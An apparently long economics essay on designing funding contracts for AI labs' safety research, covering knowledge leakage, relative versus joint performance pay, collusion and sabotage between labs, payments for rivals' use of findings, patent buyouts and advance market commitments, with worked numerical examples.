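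The two-lab example shows this when nothing leaks and the rivalry loss d rises from 4 to 6. If each lab can see its researchers' effort, it does 10 units of research. It gains 100 from its own research, loses 60 because of its rival's and spends 50, so it is 10 worse off than if neither lab had done any. Now suppose effort is hidden and researchers dislike risk so much that each lab halves its bonus, which halves its research. Each lab then gains 50, loses 30 and spends 25, half on effort and half on extra pay for risk, so it is only 5 worse off than if neither had done any.

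The result needs fierce rivalry. With d at its original value of 4, hidden effort would cut each lab's profit from research from 10 to 5. Leakage can also remove it. If d is 6 but half of each lab's research leaks, the labs hold back anyway, with a bonus of 7 when effort is visible and 3.5 when it is hidden. Hidden effort then lowers each lab's profit from 17.5 to 8.75. (Chalioti also studies contracts with leakage, but these numbers come from the two-lab example.)

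The labs in this example gain by doing less research, so a funder shouldn't take higher profits as a sign that hidden effort is harmless. A lab also may not welcome a better way to measure its researchers' work. A funder that changes how one lab measures research should watch both labs, because *Strategic incentives for innovations and market competition* (Chalioti and Serfes, 2017) shows that more risk can lead one firm to weaken its researchers' incentives while its rival strengthens them.

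### Where safety research doesn't fit

Like d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, Lacetera and Zirulia's treats research as lowering the cost of each sale. Making customers willing to pay more has the same effect, so the model can cover safety work that customers notice. The model fits poorly when research prevents a rare disaster whose damage has little to do with sales, because it links the two bonuses through sales. Without that link, a lab would have no reason to cut its proprietary bonus as leakage rises, though it would still cut its open bonus.

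The model also has only two firms, and each always loses when the other improves. With more rivals, the open bonus would be lower. If d were negative, meaning a lab gained when its rival improved, the lab would pay more for open work than for work it kept to itself. A funder could therefore test a lab's claim that it benefits when its rivals become safer by checking whether its bonuses favor work that others can use.

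### What to put in the grant

A lump sum for "open safety research" may not change any bonus, just as a flat gift did not change how much research lab A did. An earmark can still have an effect if it requires more open research than the lab would otherwise do and the funder can check that the work was done.

A payment per unit does raise the researchers' bonuses. If the funder in the two-lab example pays the lab $2 million for each unit of open research, the lab raises its open bonus from 8 to 11.0. It also raises its proprietary bonus from 10 to 11.2, because lower costs have increased its sales. The funder's payment therefore leads to some extra proprietary research as well.

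Paying the researchers directly would have the same effect in this model. The lab would keep its own bonuses for open work and lower the researchers' fixed salaries by the amount they expected from the funder. In practice, who can stop the work matters more, because a prize for researchers achieves nothing if their manager won't let them release the tool.

The model leaves out one way for a lab to undo the payment. It assumes that open work takes no time from proprietary work. If the two compete for the same hours, as in Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the lab may raise its proprietary bonuses to win back its researchers' attention. The funder should therefore ask about all of the safety team's rewards, not just those for the funded project:

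- How much of a safety researcher's bonus depends on the lab's own products, and does use by outsiders count toward it?
- Did the people who were last promoted release tools, or did they mostly improve the lab's own models?
- Can researchers help outside users during working hours?
- Who can block or delay a publication, and on what grounds?

The funder should settle publication rights before the work begins, so the lab can account for them when it sets pay. Firms commonly hold back papers until they have protected confidential information, so the contract needs to limit how long the lab can delay publication for this reason. It also needs a narrow exception for findings that would be dangerous to release, and preferably someone outside the lab would decide when it applies.

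## Choosing between relative and joint pay

A funder that pays two labs for measured results must decide how lab B's result should affect lab A's pay. Relative performance pay lowers A's pay when B does well, and joint performance pay raises it. The funder can also set A's pay independently of B's result.

The case for relative pay goes back to Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen in 1981 and to Holmström in 1982. Comparing labs' results removes the effect of shocks that hit all of them, so each lab bears less risk and asks for less money in return. Knowledge spillovers weaken this case, because some of one lab's findings contribute to another lab's result and so count against the lab that made them.

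*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys five decades of theory on the choice between relative and joint pay. In the paper's model, relative pay is best when the same luck affects both parties' results, and joint pay is best when one party's work improves the other's results. The paper examines these two effects separately, but research with knowledge spillovers usually involves both, so a funder has to weigh one against the other.

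### How much weight to give the rival's result

Suppose the funder gives each lab a score for its safety knowledge. Lab A's score is

y_A = x_A + βx_B + C + e_A

Here x is the amount of research, C is a common shock with variance T, and e_A is luck that affects only A, with variance E. B's score has the same form. On top of a fixed sum, A receives

b(y_A − g·y_B)

where b is the bonus rate and g is the comparison weight. If g is 0, the funder ignores B's score. If g is 1, A's pay depends only on the gap between the two scores. A negative g means joint pay.

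Another unit of research by A raises its own score by 1 and B's by β, so A earns b(1 − gβ) for it. If g is 1 and half the research leaks, A loses half its bonus by helping B. The funder can make up for this by raising b, but a higher b also magnifies the luck in A's pay, which has a variance of

b²[(1 − g)²T + (1 + g²)E]

The best weight is the one that makes this variance smallest while keeping the incentive, b(1 − gβ), at the level the funder needs:

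g = [(1 − β)T − βE] / [(1 − β)T + E]

In the two-lab example, each lab earns 8 from an extra unit of research, and the eighteenth unit, the last one worth doing for society, costs it 18. The funder therefore needs an incentive of 10. With T = 4, E = 1 and β = 0.5, the best weight is 0.5, the bonus rate is 13.3, and the variance of A's pay is 400. The variance would be 500 if the funder ignored B's score and 800 if it paid on the gap alone. If a lab wants an extra $1 million for every 100 of variance, the funder must pay each lab an extra $4 million under the best weight, $5 million if it ignores the other lab's score, or $8 million if it pays on the gap alone.

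The next table keeps the incentive at 10 and changes only the leakage:

| Spillover share β | Best weight g | Variance with the best weight | Variance ignoring the rival | Variance paying on the gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 180 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1 | −1 | 450 | 500 | No incentive at any bonus rate |

Comparing the labs' scores helps only if β is below T/(T + E), the correlation between the two labs' luck, which is 0.8 here. A high score for B may mean that the test was easy, which is a reason to discount A's score, or that A produced findings B could use, which is a reason to pay A more. When β is above 0.8, the second explanation matters more and joint pay is better. With full leakage, both scores measure the same total, so the gap between them is due only to luck.

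Comparison still stops helping at β = 0.8 when A has more rivals. Their average score varies less than a single rival's score, so the lowest variance at β = 0.5 falls from 400 to 350 with four rivals instead of one.

A funder can estimate the correlation more safely from tests that both labs took before either could study the other's work. Leaked findings also make scores rise together, so the raw correlation between the labs' past scores would make relative pay look too attractive.

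The funder can also reduce the problem through the timing of the test, because the β in this formula is leakage into the score. If both labs must submit their detectors on the same day, before either publishes, little of A's new work can affect B's score, even if B adopts all of it a month later. The funder can then use a weight close to 0.8 and still get the benefit of the spillover. This works best for a single round. If the labs expect another, each will worry that what it publishes now will raise its rival's next score.

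### Tournaments

Lazear and Rosen studied tournaments, a simple form of relative pay in which whoever does better wins a fixed prize, however small the margin. A tournament is useful when judges can tell which of two detectors is better but not how good either is. Fleckinger and colleagues show that tournaments work better than separate bonuses if the measure of absolute performance is wrong often enough. Someone also has to win the prize, so the funder cannot save money by giving everyone low marks.

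Leakage makes tournaments more expensive. If the labs in the example are level and half of their research leaks, another unit of research by A raises its chance of winning by about 14 percentage points, compared with 28 if nothing leaked, assuming that luck follows a bell curve. Giving A an incentive of $10 million for that unit would therefore take a prize of $71 million instead of $35 million.

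Even that $71 million prize would fail, because going from 8 units of research to 18 costs a lab $50 million more than the research earns it in the market, and an even chance of winning the prize is worth only about $35 million. A lab that expected its rival to do 18 units would do better to give up on the prize and stay at 8. The largest prize that keeps both labs competing is about $50 million, and it raises research to only about 15 units each. A bonus that grows with a lab's margin over its rival doesn't have this problem, because each extra unit of research earns the lab more money.

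Labs are more likely to give up when they are unequal. Fleckinger and colleagues cite Brown's study of golf, in which less talented players did worse when highly skilled ones took part. A funder with one strong applicant and one weak one should probably not use a tournament. Open prizes for reaching a stated goal raise different problems, which a later section covers.

### When one party's work helps or hinders another's

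Shan (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Research Agents*, studies a firm with two researchers who work through the stages of a project. Discoveries arrive at random but tend to come sooner when the researchers work. The firm sees who makes each discovery but cannot see who is working.

Suppose researcher B makes three discoveries a year if A works and two if A shirks. A discovery by B then suggests that A has been working, so the firm should raise A's pay as well as B's. Now suppose B still makes two discoveries a year if A shirks but only one if A works, because A uses up the computing they share. A discovery by B then suggests that A has been shirking, so the firm should lower A's pay. If A's work doesn't affect B's discoveries, they shouldn't affect A's pay. Shan calls efforts that help each other complements and efforts that hinder each other substitutes.

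This agrees with the comparison formula, because Shan's model has no common shocks, and when T is 0 the best weight is −β. Joint pay is then better if there is any leakage, and relative pay is better only if β is negative, meaning that each party's work lowers the other's result. This could happen if two labs hire from the same small group of safety researchers. A funder that sees both helpful findings and competition for staff should estimate the net effect of each lab's work on the other's score.

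Shan's examples fit the theory but do not test it. He describes Apple as a firm that keeps its teams apart and makes them compete, and Google and Facebook as firms that encourage teams to talk. He argues that large firms with plenty of cash pay researchers in shares because shares reward cooperation.

Joint pay is more expensive if the firm can see only the team's discoveries. Suppose two researchers make three discoveries a year together and either would make two alone. Each person's work then adds only one. A researcher who shirked would still be rewarded for two of the three discoveries, so the reward per discovery has to be three times as large as it would be if the team found nothing without her.

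Holmström pointed out in 1982 that a team cannot fully solve this by dividing the proceeds among its members. If a better result is worth an extra $1 million, the members cannot each receive the whole million. An outside funder can pay each lab the full $1 million and lower the labs' fixed payments to compensate.

Joint pay can also leave both labs shirking when each lab's work is worth much more if the other does its part. Suppose a joint project succeeds 80% of the time if both labs work, 40% of the time if one does and 20% of the time if neither does. Working costs each lab $1 million. Paying each lab a $2.5 million bonus for success is just enough to make it work if it expects the other to work. But if each expects the other to shirk, both will shirk, because working would add only $0.5 million to a lab's expected bonus.

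Fleckinger and colleagues describe two remedies. The funder can publicly promise one lab $5 million, enough to make it work whatever the other does, and the other lab will then work for $2.5 million. Alternatively, lab B can start only after seeing what lab A has done. A then knows that if it shirks, B will too, which would cut the chance of success to 20%, so A will work for a bonus of about $1.7 million. The second remedy is cheaper, but B must be able to judge A's work before starting its own.

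### Dividing pay for a joint result

With several contributors of different kinds, the funder also has to decide who gets the largest bonus for a joint success. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, consider a team whose members choose how hard to work, where the payer sees only how the project turns out. They find that the answer depends on three things about each member:

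- productivity, or how much the team's performance improves with a little more of that member's effort;
- centrality, or how much that effort makes other people's effort worth more, both directly and through a chain of colleagues;
- responsiveness, or how much more effort the member will make for another dollar.

In the best contract, the product of the three is the same for every member who receives incentive pay. If A's product were higher than B's, the payer could do better by moving some of B's bonus to A.

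For example, suppose lab A builds testing tools that make the work of labs B and C more useful, and their work makes A's tools more useful in return. B and C do nothing for each other. If effort levels are a, b and c, the project succeeds with probability

a + b + c + ab + ac

and effort costs each lab half its square. The funder promises the labs half the project's value between them if it succeeds. The best division gives A half of this money and B and C a quarter each, and the project succeeds 78% of the time. With equal shares it would succeed 74% of the time, and if A got nothing, only 50%. All three labs have the same productivity when they work alone, so A's larger share comes entirely from the links.

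This division rewards contributors for what their effort makes possible, while Shapley's method divides credit for work already done. The two can give different answers, and a funder that wants to get more work out of the team should choose this division. Dasaratha and colleagues find that as spillovers become stronger, pay should depend less on what people could produce alone and more on how much they help others. In a numerical example with large spillovers, a payer who ignores them misses out on most of the possible profit.

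Stronger links don't always bring a member more pay, because the funder may need to adjust everyone else's bonus too. Pay should be more equal when the whole team depends on every contribution, and more concentrated on the most productive members when one person's work can easily replace another's. The funder must know how contributions interact to set pay this way. If it can only guess, modest differences in pay are safer than large ones.

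### When the funder doesn't know all the shortcuts

So far the funder has known what the labs could do, even if it couldn't see what they did. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, studies which contract gives the payer the best worst-case result when workers may have shortcuts the payer doesn't know about. He finds that joint pay does best even when two workers can't affect each other's results and no shared luck affects both, a case where the usual theory gives no reason to link their pay.

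In a dollar version of his example, two researchers each do a separate task, and each success is worth $1 million to the payer. Honest work costs a researcher $250,000 in effort and always succeeds. The payer considers one contract that pays each researcher $500,000 if she succeeds, and another that pays each of them $500,000 only if both succeed. If both work, the contracts cost the same.

The worst case is a shortcut that takes no effort and succeeds slightly more than half the time. Both researchers prefer the shortcut under either contract. With individual bonuses, the payer gets about $500,000 of value per researcher, pays $250,000, and keeps $250,000. With joint bonuses, both succeed only a quarter of the time, so the payer pays $125,000 per researcher and keeps $375,000, which makes the loss from the shortcut smaller.

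This advantage matters most to a funder that worries about unknown ways of gaming a test, since a funder that knows its labs well has less reason to care about the worst case. The result also assumes that neither researcher can interfere with the other. Kambhampati describes work by Dai and Toikka, who drop that assumption and find that contracts that make people compete can leave the payer with nothing in the worst case. In their model, the safest contract gives each person a fixed share of the value the team produces. Both results count against relative pay when the funder knows little about what the labs can do to the score.

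### What happens when managers compete on profit

A lab's owners may already pay its managers in a way that changes how much research the lab does. Suppose lab A's manager earns more when A's profit rises and less when B's does, losing h times as much from each dollar of B's profit as she gains from each dollar of A's. In the two-lab example, an extra unit of A's research raises B's profit by a net 1, so A's manager chooses 8 − h units instead of 8.

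With h = 0.5, a manager paid on relative profit does 12 units of research if nothing leaks, 7.5 if half leaks and 3 if everything does. Without the comparison, she would do 10, 8 and 6 units. Relative pay therefore raises research when β, the share that leaks, is below 0.4 and lowers it above that. Cooperation between the labs starts to raise research at the same threshold.

Published models of managers' pay show a similar pattern, though they often tie pay to sales instead of relative profit. In *R&D in a strategic delegation game*, owners reward managers for sales when little research leaks, which leads their firms to do more research. When much of it leaks, owners penalize sales and their firms do less. Kopel and Riegler (2008), in *Delegation in an R&D Game with Spillovers*, find that with leakage and low production costs, owners may discourage their managers from competing hard, in which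 case research falls, profits rise and society is worse off. In *R&D in a strategic delegation game*, however, profits are lower than in owner-run firms at every level of leakage. According to *R&D spillovers and strategic delegation in oligopolistic contests* (2004), collusive outcomes become very likely when leakage is at its maximum.

Paying managers for a rival's profit can harm customers. *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2020) studies such contracts in a model where firms do no research. If firms compete on price, each owner chooses to reward its manager for the rival's profit, because this discourages price cuts. With products as similar as those in the two-lab example, the paper's formulas imply that a manager values each dollar of the rival's profit as much as 67 cents of her own firm's, and that prices are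 80% higher than without such contracts. A funder that wants joint pay should therefore tie it to safety results and never to a rival's profits or sales.

### How often firms compare themselves with close rivals

Firms do judge their executives against other companies, but close rivals play a small role. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) examines more than 350,000 executive contracts at listed American firms from 2006 to 2021. About 10% of the performance goals were relative, and many of these compared the firm with a broad stock index, such as the S&P 500. Among firms with relative contracts in 2021, about 40% used only indexes, and another 25% tied less than a fifth of the contracts' value to a named group of peers.

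*Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1989) found a similar preference decades earlier. Chief executives' pay and job security rose when their own firm did well and fell when other firms did well, but the comparison was more likely to be with the whole market than with their industry.

Fear of sabotage may be one reason firms avoid relative pay. An executive paid to beat a rival can gain by cutting prices so far that both firms lose money, as long as the rival loses more. *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion* (Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this with illegal cartels, whose members agree not to compete hard and so have less opportunity to hurt one another. Cartel members were about 60% more likely than other firms to use relative pay, and more than twice as likely in concentrated industries. When the authorities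 broke up a cartel, its members were about five times as likely as usual to drop relative pay that year.

Bloomfield and colleagues found that cartel membership predicted later use of relative pay but not earlier use, which makes it less likely that relative pay pushed firms into cartels. They also found that relative pay was associated with higher output and more advertising only among firms outside cartels. These findings are good evidence that firms take sabotage seriously. None of these studies measured research leakage, so they cannot show whether leakage also discourages firms from comparing themselves with close rivals.

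### Secrecy

Relative pay gives a lab another reason to withhold its findings. Under the best relative contract in the example, with g = 0.5 and a bonus rate of 13.3, each unit of knowledge that reaches B costs A $6.7 million in pay, on top of the $4 million it loses in the market. If A produces 18 units of research and half of them leak, it could gain $96 million by stopping the leaks, compared with $36 million if the funder ignored B's score.

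If both labs stopped all leaks, the result would be worse than having no funder. The funder set a high bonus rate to make up for leakage, so without leakage each lab would do 23.3 units of research, well past the point where it is worth the cost. Society's total gain would be $16 million. With the usual leakage, it would be $224 million with no funder and $324 million if each lab did 18 units. The saving in payment for risk would be only $1 million per lab.

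The warning signs are papers that come out later than they used to, tools released without a part that outsiders need, and a drop in β after the contract begins. Outside engineers can check for a drop in β by repeating their estimate of how much work the lab's findings save a rival.

Joint pay can remove A's motive to withhold knowledge from B. If the funder pays A 8 for each point of its own score and 4 for each point of B's, A still gets an incentive of 10 per unit of research. It also earns 4 for each unit of knowledge that reaches B, which exactly offsets its loss in the market. The variance of A's pay rises to 656, so the payment for risk rises from $4 million to about $6.6 million per lab. That increase is a low price for removing the motive if the labs can control what leaks. The next section covers another remedy, which is to pay labs directly when rivals use their knowledge.

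### Sabotage

A lab can also raise its relative score by lowering its rival's. Under the same relative contract, A would spend up to $6.7 million to lower B's score by one point, even if nobody learned anything from it. Gibbons and Murphy warned that relative pay encourages people to sabotage their colleagues' measured results. They thought this unlikely among chief executives, who interact little with one another. AI labs have more opportunity for sabotage, since they test each other's models and hire each other's staff. A lab that wrote the test could fill it with the kinds of deception its rival's detector misses.

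The clearest warning sign is a lab that does badly only on tests its rival was involved in. The funder should run the tests itself or hire someone who works for neither lab to run them. It could also choose a benchmark that the labs cannot influence. Bloomfield and colleagues found that comparison with a broad index was not associated with more aggressive competition, presumably because a single firm has little effect on an index.

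A more distant yardstick removes less luck from a lab's pay, but leakage makes this loss small. Suppose a university team takes the same test, uses none of the labs' findings, and is half as exposed to the common shock. If its score has the same total variance as a lab's, using it as the yardstick gives A's pay a variance of 420, only slightly more than the 400 from using B. Under this contract, A would gain nothing from B's failures.

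The funder could also test an old detector that nobody is allowed to update. If the test is easy, the old detector will score well too. Comparing new detectors with the old one therefore corrects for an easy test, but not for a research problem that turned out to be easier than anyone expected.

### Collusion

Relative pay gives labs a reason to slow down together. If A's pay depends only on the gap between the scores, both labs can do less research and still earn the same. In the example, labs paid this way would each do 18 units of research if they acted separately and 9 if they colluded. They would also each do 9 with no funder if they maximized joint profit.

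Each extra unit of research by A changes B's pay by b(β − g). The labs can therefore gain from the funder's payments by slacking together only if g is greater than β. When β = 0.5, the best weight g equals β, so this incentive to collude disappears. When less research leaks, the best weight is higher than β, and the risk of collusion is greatest in the cases where comparing the labs looks most useful.

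Fleckinger and colleagues cite research by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul on a fruit farm that paid workers according to how their output compared with their colleagues'. When the farm switched to paying each worker for their own output alone, the average worker's productivity rose by 50%. Under the earlier scheme, workers had been able to watch one another and hold back effort together. Labs don't see each other's work all day, as fruit pickers do, but they share staff, investors and conferences.

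A funder should suspect that the labs are slowing down together if both miss milestones that outsiders consider easy while the gap between them stays small. An agreement to share the funder's money whoever wins is a clearer sign. The simplest remedy is to keep the comparison weight at or below β. Requiring a minimum score for any payment also helps, because labs that slow down together could then both lose their money.

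If the labs can watch each other closely over many years, joint pay may be better even when some of the same luck affects both their results. Each lab can threaten to stop working if the other does, which gives both a reason to work at no cost to the funder. Fleckinger and colleagues give a condition for this in a model where each project either succeeds or fails. If a lab that shirks still succeeds 30% of the time, and labs care about next year 90% as much as this year, joint pay is cheaper than relative pay as long as the correlation between their results is below about 0.21. The funder can't rely on this threat if grants are short or the labs hide their work from each other.

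## Paying a lab when rivals use its findings

Joint pay gives lab A a reason to let its findings reach lab B, but it ties A's income to B's whole score, including B's luck and own work. A spillover-contingent payment depends only on what B took from A, but someone has to trace what B took.

### Two rates

In the two-lab example, the funder can pay separately for what A's research adds to A's knowledge and to B's, with an own-research rate for each unit A does and a use rate for each unit of A's research that B uses. (All sums in the example are in millions of dollars.)

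The principle is to pay A everyone else's net gain. When A holds another unit of knowledge, customers and the public gain 6 and B loses 4, so the own-research rate is 2. This equals w − a, where w is society's gain of 12 and a is the 10 that A already earns. When B holds another unit, B gains 10 and customers and the public gain 6, so the use rate is 16.

The use rate is more than the 12 that society gains from B's unit, because the 12 already includes A's loss of 4. A bears that loss in the market. If the funder paid only 12, A would keep 8 of it and stop at 16 units of research. The use rate must therefore be w + d, which makes A's gain from another unit of research

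a + (w − a) + β[(w + d) − d] = 10 + 2 + 0.5 × (16 − 4) = 18

A now does 18 units instead of 8, the best amount for society.

A funder who learns that d is negative should estimate society's gain, w, again before cutting the use rate. If A gained 3 whenever B became safer (d = −3) and w were still 12, A would already collect 3 of the 12 in the market, and the use rate would fall to 9. But in the earlier calculation with d = −3, customers and the public still gained 6 on top of what the labs gained, so w rose to 19 and the use rate is 19 − 3 = 16, the same as before. The own-research rate rises from 2 to 9 because A's progress now helps B instead of hurting it.

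Neither rate contains β, so the same two rates produce the best amount of research however much leaks. The funder has to measure how much B uses but doesn't have to predict it.

A also gains from making its findings easier to use. Each additional unit that B uses brings A $16 million and costs it $4 million, so A's net gain is $12 million, the same as society's. If better documentation raised β from 0.5 to 0.6, B would use 1.8 more of A's 18 units, so A would write the documentation if it cost less than $21.6 million. Under the relative contract in the previous section, A would have paid to keep B from using its findings.

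### What the funder pays

Each lab does 18 units and its rival uses 9 of them, so the funder pays each lab 2 × 18 + 16 × 9 = $180 million. The two labs together receive $360 million for research that raises society's total gain by $100 million. Most of the payment is a transfer, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. But if each dollar of tax raised to fund the scheme discourages 30 cents' worth of useful activity, society loses $108 million, more than the $100 million it gains.

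Suppose the funder pays a lab only for research beyond its baseline, the 8 units it would have done anyway. This costs $100 million per lab, because each of the 10 extra units earns the lab $2 million directly and $8 million through B's use. But a lab that convinces the funder that its baseline is 5 collects another $30 million without doing any more research. Using last year's research as the baseline is worse. Another unit this year would earn the lab $10 million now but raise next year's baseline by one, reducing next year's payment by $10 million, so the lab would have almost no incentive to do more.

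A fixed charge avoids this. The funder pays both rates on all research but charges each lab a fixed sum to join the scheme. A lab that stayed out while its rival joined would make a profit of $50 million from research, and a lab that joined would make $180 million before the charge. Any charge below $130 million therefore keeps both labs in, and the funder's net cost can fall to about $50 million per lab. The charge doesn't depend on the baseline a lab reports. However, a funder who misjudges a lab's costs may set the charge too high, and the lab would then decline to join.

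### Use that nobody can trace

If auditors can trace only half of what B uses, the funder must double the use rate to $32 million per verified unit to give A the same incentive. Honest labs receive the same total, but each faked unit now earns $32 million instead of $16 million. If auditors catch one fake in ten, the penalty must exceed nine times the payment to make faking unprofitable, so the doubled rate raises the minimum penalty from $144 million to $288 million per unit. Few labs would sign such a contract. Catching half of all fakes would lower the minimum to $32 million, so the funder would probably do better to pay for more auditing than to write harsher clauses.

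Doubling the rate is correct only if the traced half is typical of all use. Auditors might trace 90% of the use of a downloadable tool but only 10% of the use of a theoretical idea. At 32 per verified unit, A would earn about 29 for each unit of the tool that B really used. For the idea, A would earn 3.2, less than the 4 it loses in the market, so labs would abandon theory. Separate rates would fix the incentive, but the rate for theory would be 160, and a lab would also earn 160 for each unit of use it faked. A funder should look for another way to pay for findings this hard to trace.

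### Licensing inside a joint venture

Rivals could pay each other for findings. B gains 10 from each unit it uses and A loses 4, so both would accept a license fee between 4 and 10. At a fee of 4, A does 10 units of research, and at a fee of 10 it does 13. Even the highest fee doesn't include what customers and the public gain. But if B pays 10, the funder needs to add only 6 per unit used, and its cost per lab falls from $180 million to $90 million. However, B will ignore any finding worth less to it than the fee, which is the waste Arrow objected to.

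Firms also have to be willing to reveal what they know. The American computer companies that founded the research consortium MCC in 1982 were at first reluctant to send it their best researchers. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, use this case to introduce a model in which firms share knowledge, then separately try to turn it into an innovation, and finally compete to sell it. A firm can conceal knowledge but cannot claim more than it has. The firm that reveals the most becomes the leader, and the other firms owe it a fee if they succeed.

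Suppose two firms pursue an innovation worth $100 million, a second success adds nothing, and each firm succeeds half the time once the leader has shared its knowledge. A success by the follower is then worth $50 million to society on average, since half the time the leader will have succeeded anyway. If the follower earns $100 million and pays the leader a $50 million fee, it keeps $50 million, so it makes the right amount of effort. The follower owes the fee only if it earns the full $100 million in the market. This keeps the leader from starting a price war when both firms succeed, because it would lose the fee.

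These fees are enough to get members to reveal all their knowledge if success is likely. For a venture with N members, a sufficient condition is that each has at least a 1 in N chance of success even with the lowest level of knowledge. The fees can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable. A firm that has it can reveal a small part to become the leader, then use the rest to win alone against rivals who will almost certainly fail. Bhattacharya and colleagues solve this by having every follower pay the leader an entry fee before starting its own research, provided the leader can also limit the number of followers. They acknowledge that antitrust authorities might object. An outside funder could pay the followers' entry fees, which would reward the leader without excluding anyone for lack of money.

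Their scheme only has to identify the firm that revealed the most. They designed it this way because followers can often pass off what they have just learned as their own, which hides how much each knew before. But the scheme assumes that the best-informed firm has nothing to learn from the others, which is false if one lab knows how deception arises in training and another knows how to detect it. In *Knowledge as a public good*, d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998) allow for this and prove that payments can lead every firm to share everything and then make the right effort, without any outside money. The proof assumes that a firm can't infer anything from its own knowledge about what the others know, which is doubtful for labs that hire each other's staff.

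The guarantee that every firm will want to join also holds only before the firms acquire their knowledge. A lab that has already made a valuable discovery may expect to do better outside the venture. Labs should therefore sign a sharing agreement before the research starts.

### How little the discloser may get

A lab that shares its knowledge with a rival may get very little when they bargain. In *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge* (2000), d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet study two firms racing for one patent. The better-informed firm can license its knowledge to the other, which owes the fee only if it makes the invention first. At that point it can afford to pay, and a court can more easily verify that the knowledge was transferred.

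Their formulas give a range for the fee. For example, an invention might be worth $100 million to whichever lab makes it first. A would take a little over three years on average and B would take ten, and both discount the future at 10% a year. If A keeps its knowledge to itself, its prospects are worth $60 million and B's are worth $20 million. If A shares everything, B becomes as fast as A, and the total rises from $80 million to about $86 million because the invention comes sooner. But without a fee, A's prospects fall to $43 million. A therefore needs B to pay at least 40% of the invention's value if B makes it first, and B will pay at most 53%.

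The size of the fee depends on who makes the offers. D'Aspremont and colleagues find that if B makes them, it can obtain all of A's knowledge and keep the whole $6 million gain. Such a fee compensates the discloser for its lost advantage but pays nothing toward the cost of the discovery. In the two-lab example, it would correspond to a use rate of 4 instead of 16.

The bargaining is harder still when B can leave with the idea. *Contracting and Ideas Disclosure in the Innovation Process* (Martimort, Poudou and Sand-Zantman, 2009) considers an inventor who needs a developer and knows better than the developer how good the idea is. An inventor with a good idea can prove it by taking more of the payment as royalties, which are worth little if the idea fails. But the developer then gets a smaller share and works less hard. If legal protection is strong enough to make only the best ideas worth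 stealing, inventors may prefer to keep the quality of their ideas vague.

A safety funder can apply the royalty test by letting a lab choose between a modest payment now and a larger one that depends on later use of its finding. A lab that knows its finding is weak will tend to take the money now. Because the funder pays the lab, a rival developer that uses the finding keeps its full share of the returns.

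### Buying the finding outright

A funder could also buy a finding and give it away. In 1839 the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, for pensions of 6,000 francs a year to Louis Daguerre and 4,000 to his partner. Within months Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other inventors were improving the lenses and the chemistry.

Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposes using an auction to set the price a government offers for a patent. The government collects sealed bids and uses them to estimate the patent's private value. It then offers the inventor that value times a fixed markup, and the inventor may refuse. Most of the patents it buys go into the public domain, but it sells a few, chosen at random, to the highest bidder. Since any bid may turn out to be binding, bidders have a reason to offer what they think the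 patent is worth.

The markup brings the inventor's reward closer to society's gain. Kremer concludes from earlier studies of research returns that the markup should be at least 2, and that 3.33 could be right for original research. In the two-lab example, a unit of knowledge that A keeps to itself is worth 10. If the funder buys it and B can use all of it, the right price is 2 + 16 = 18, a markup of 1.8.

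The markup also gets inventors to sell. Suppose a patent is equally likely to be worth any amount between $10 million and $30 million, and only the inventor knows its value. Without a markup, an inventor accepts only offers above that value. Bidders expect this, so they bid $10 million and nobody sells. If the government doubles the bidders' estimate, they bid $20 million, the government offers $40 million, and every inventor accepts. Real patent values are more lopsided, so some inventors would still refuse.

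When patents are useful mainly in combination, a funder that paid for what each one adds to the others would pay more than the whole set is worth, as with the deception detector that three groups built together. Labs would also learn to split their findings into pieces. Kremer proposes that the government buy such patents as a set.

The auction itself is a poor fit for safety research. Few labs could bid, many of them have investors in common, and an inventor can gain by bribing bidders to raise the price. Basing the price on the third-highest bid forces the inventor to bribe three companies instead of one, but this gives limited protection when there are only five or six possible bidders. Safety findings are also often unpatented. For industries with few bidders or weak patents, Kremer suggests something very close to a use rate, in which the government pays according to sales after the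 buyout, multiplied by an official estimate of what each sale is worth to customers.

Eli Whitney received an early payment of this kind for the cotton gin. He earned little from his patent, since local carpenters could copy the machine. He sold the rights for North Carolina and Tennessee to the state governments, which taxed cotton gins and passed the proceeds on to him, so his income from those sales depended on how many people used his invention. South Carolina instead bought the rights for a fixed $50,000. It stopped paying in 1803, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested, before its legislature relented the next year.

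### Promising the money first

South Carolina's behavior is an extreme case of hold-up, in which a buyer takes advantage of a seller that has already spent its money. A funder in the two-lab example faces the same temptation, because once A has finished its research, the funder can get A to release the findings for slightly more than the 4 per unit that A will lose in the market. If A expects this, and expects nothing for its own units either, it does 10 units of research instead of 18.

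An advance market commitment is a binding promise to pay for each unit of a product that people take up, made before the product exists or reaches its market. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* explains that manufacturers received a top-up payment that made these markets more profitable, and in return accepted a price cap that kept the vaccine affordable. According to Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, companies developed three vaccines that reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

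These totals show that the vaccines reached children, but not how many would have reached them without the pledge. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation of the paper, recommends further checks on its estimates. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) reviewed this case and similar commitments in Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine program. They found that such commitments held strong promise but thought they needed to be combined with other measures.

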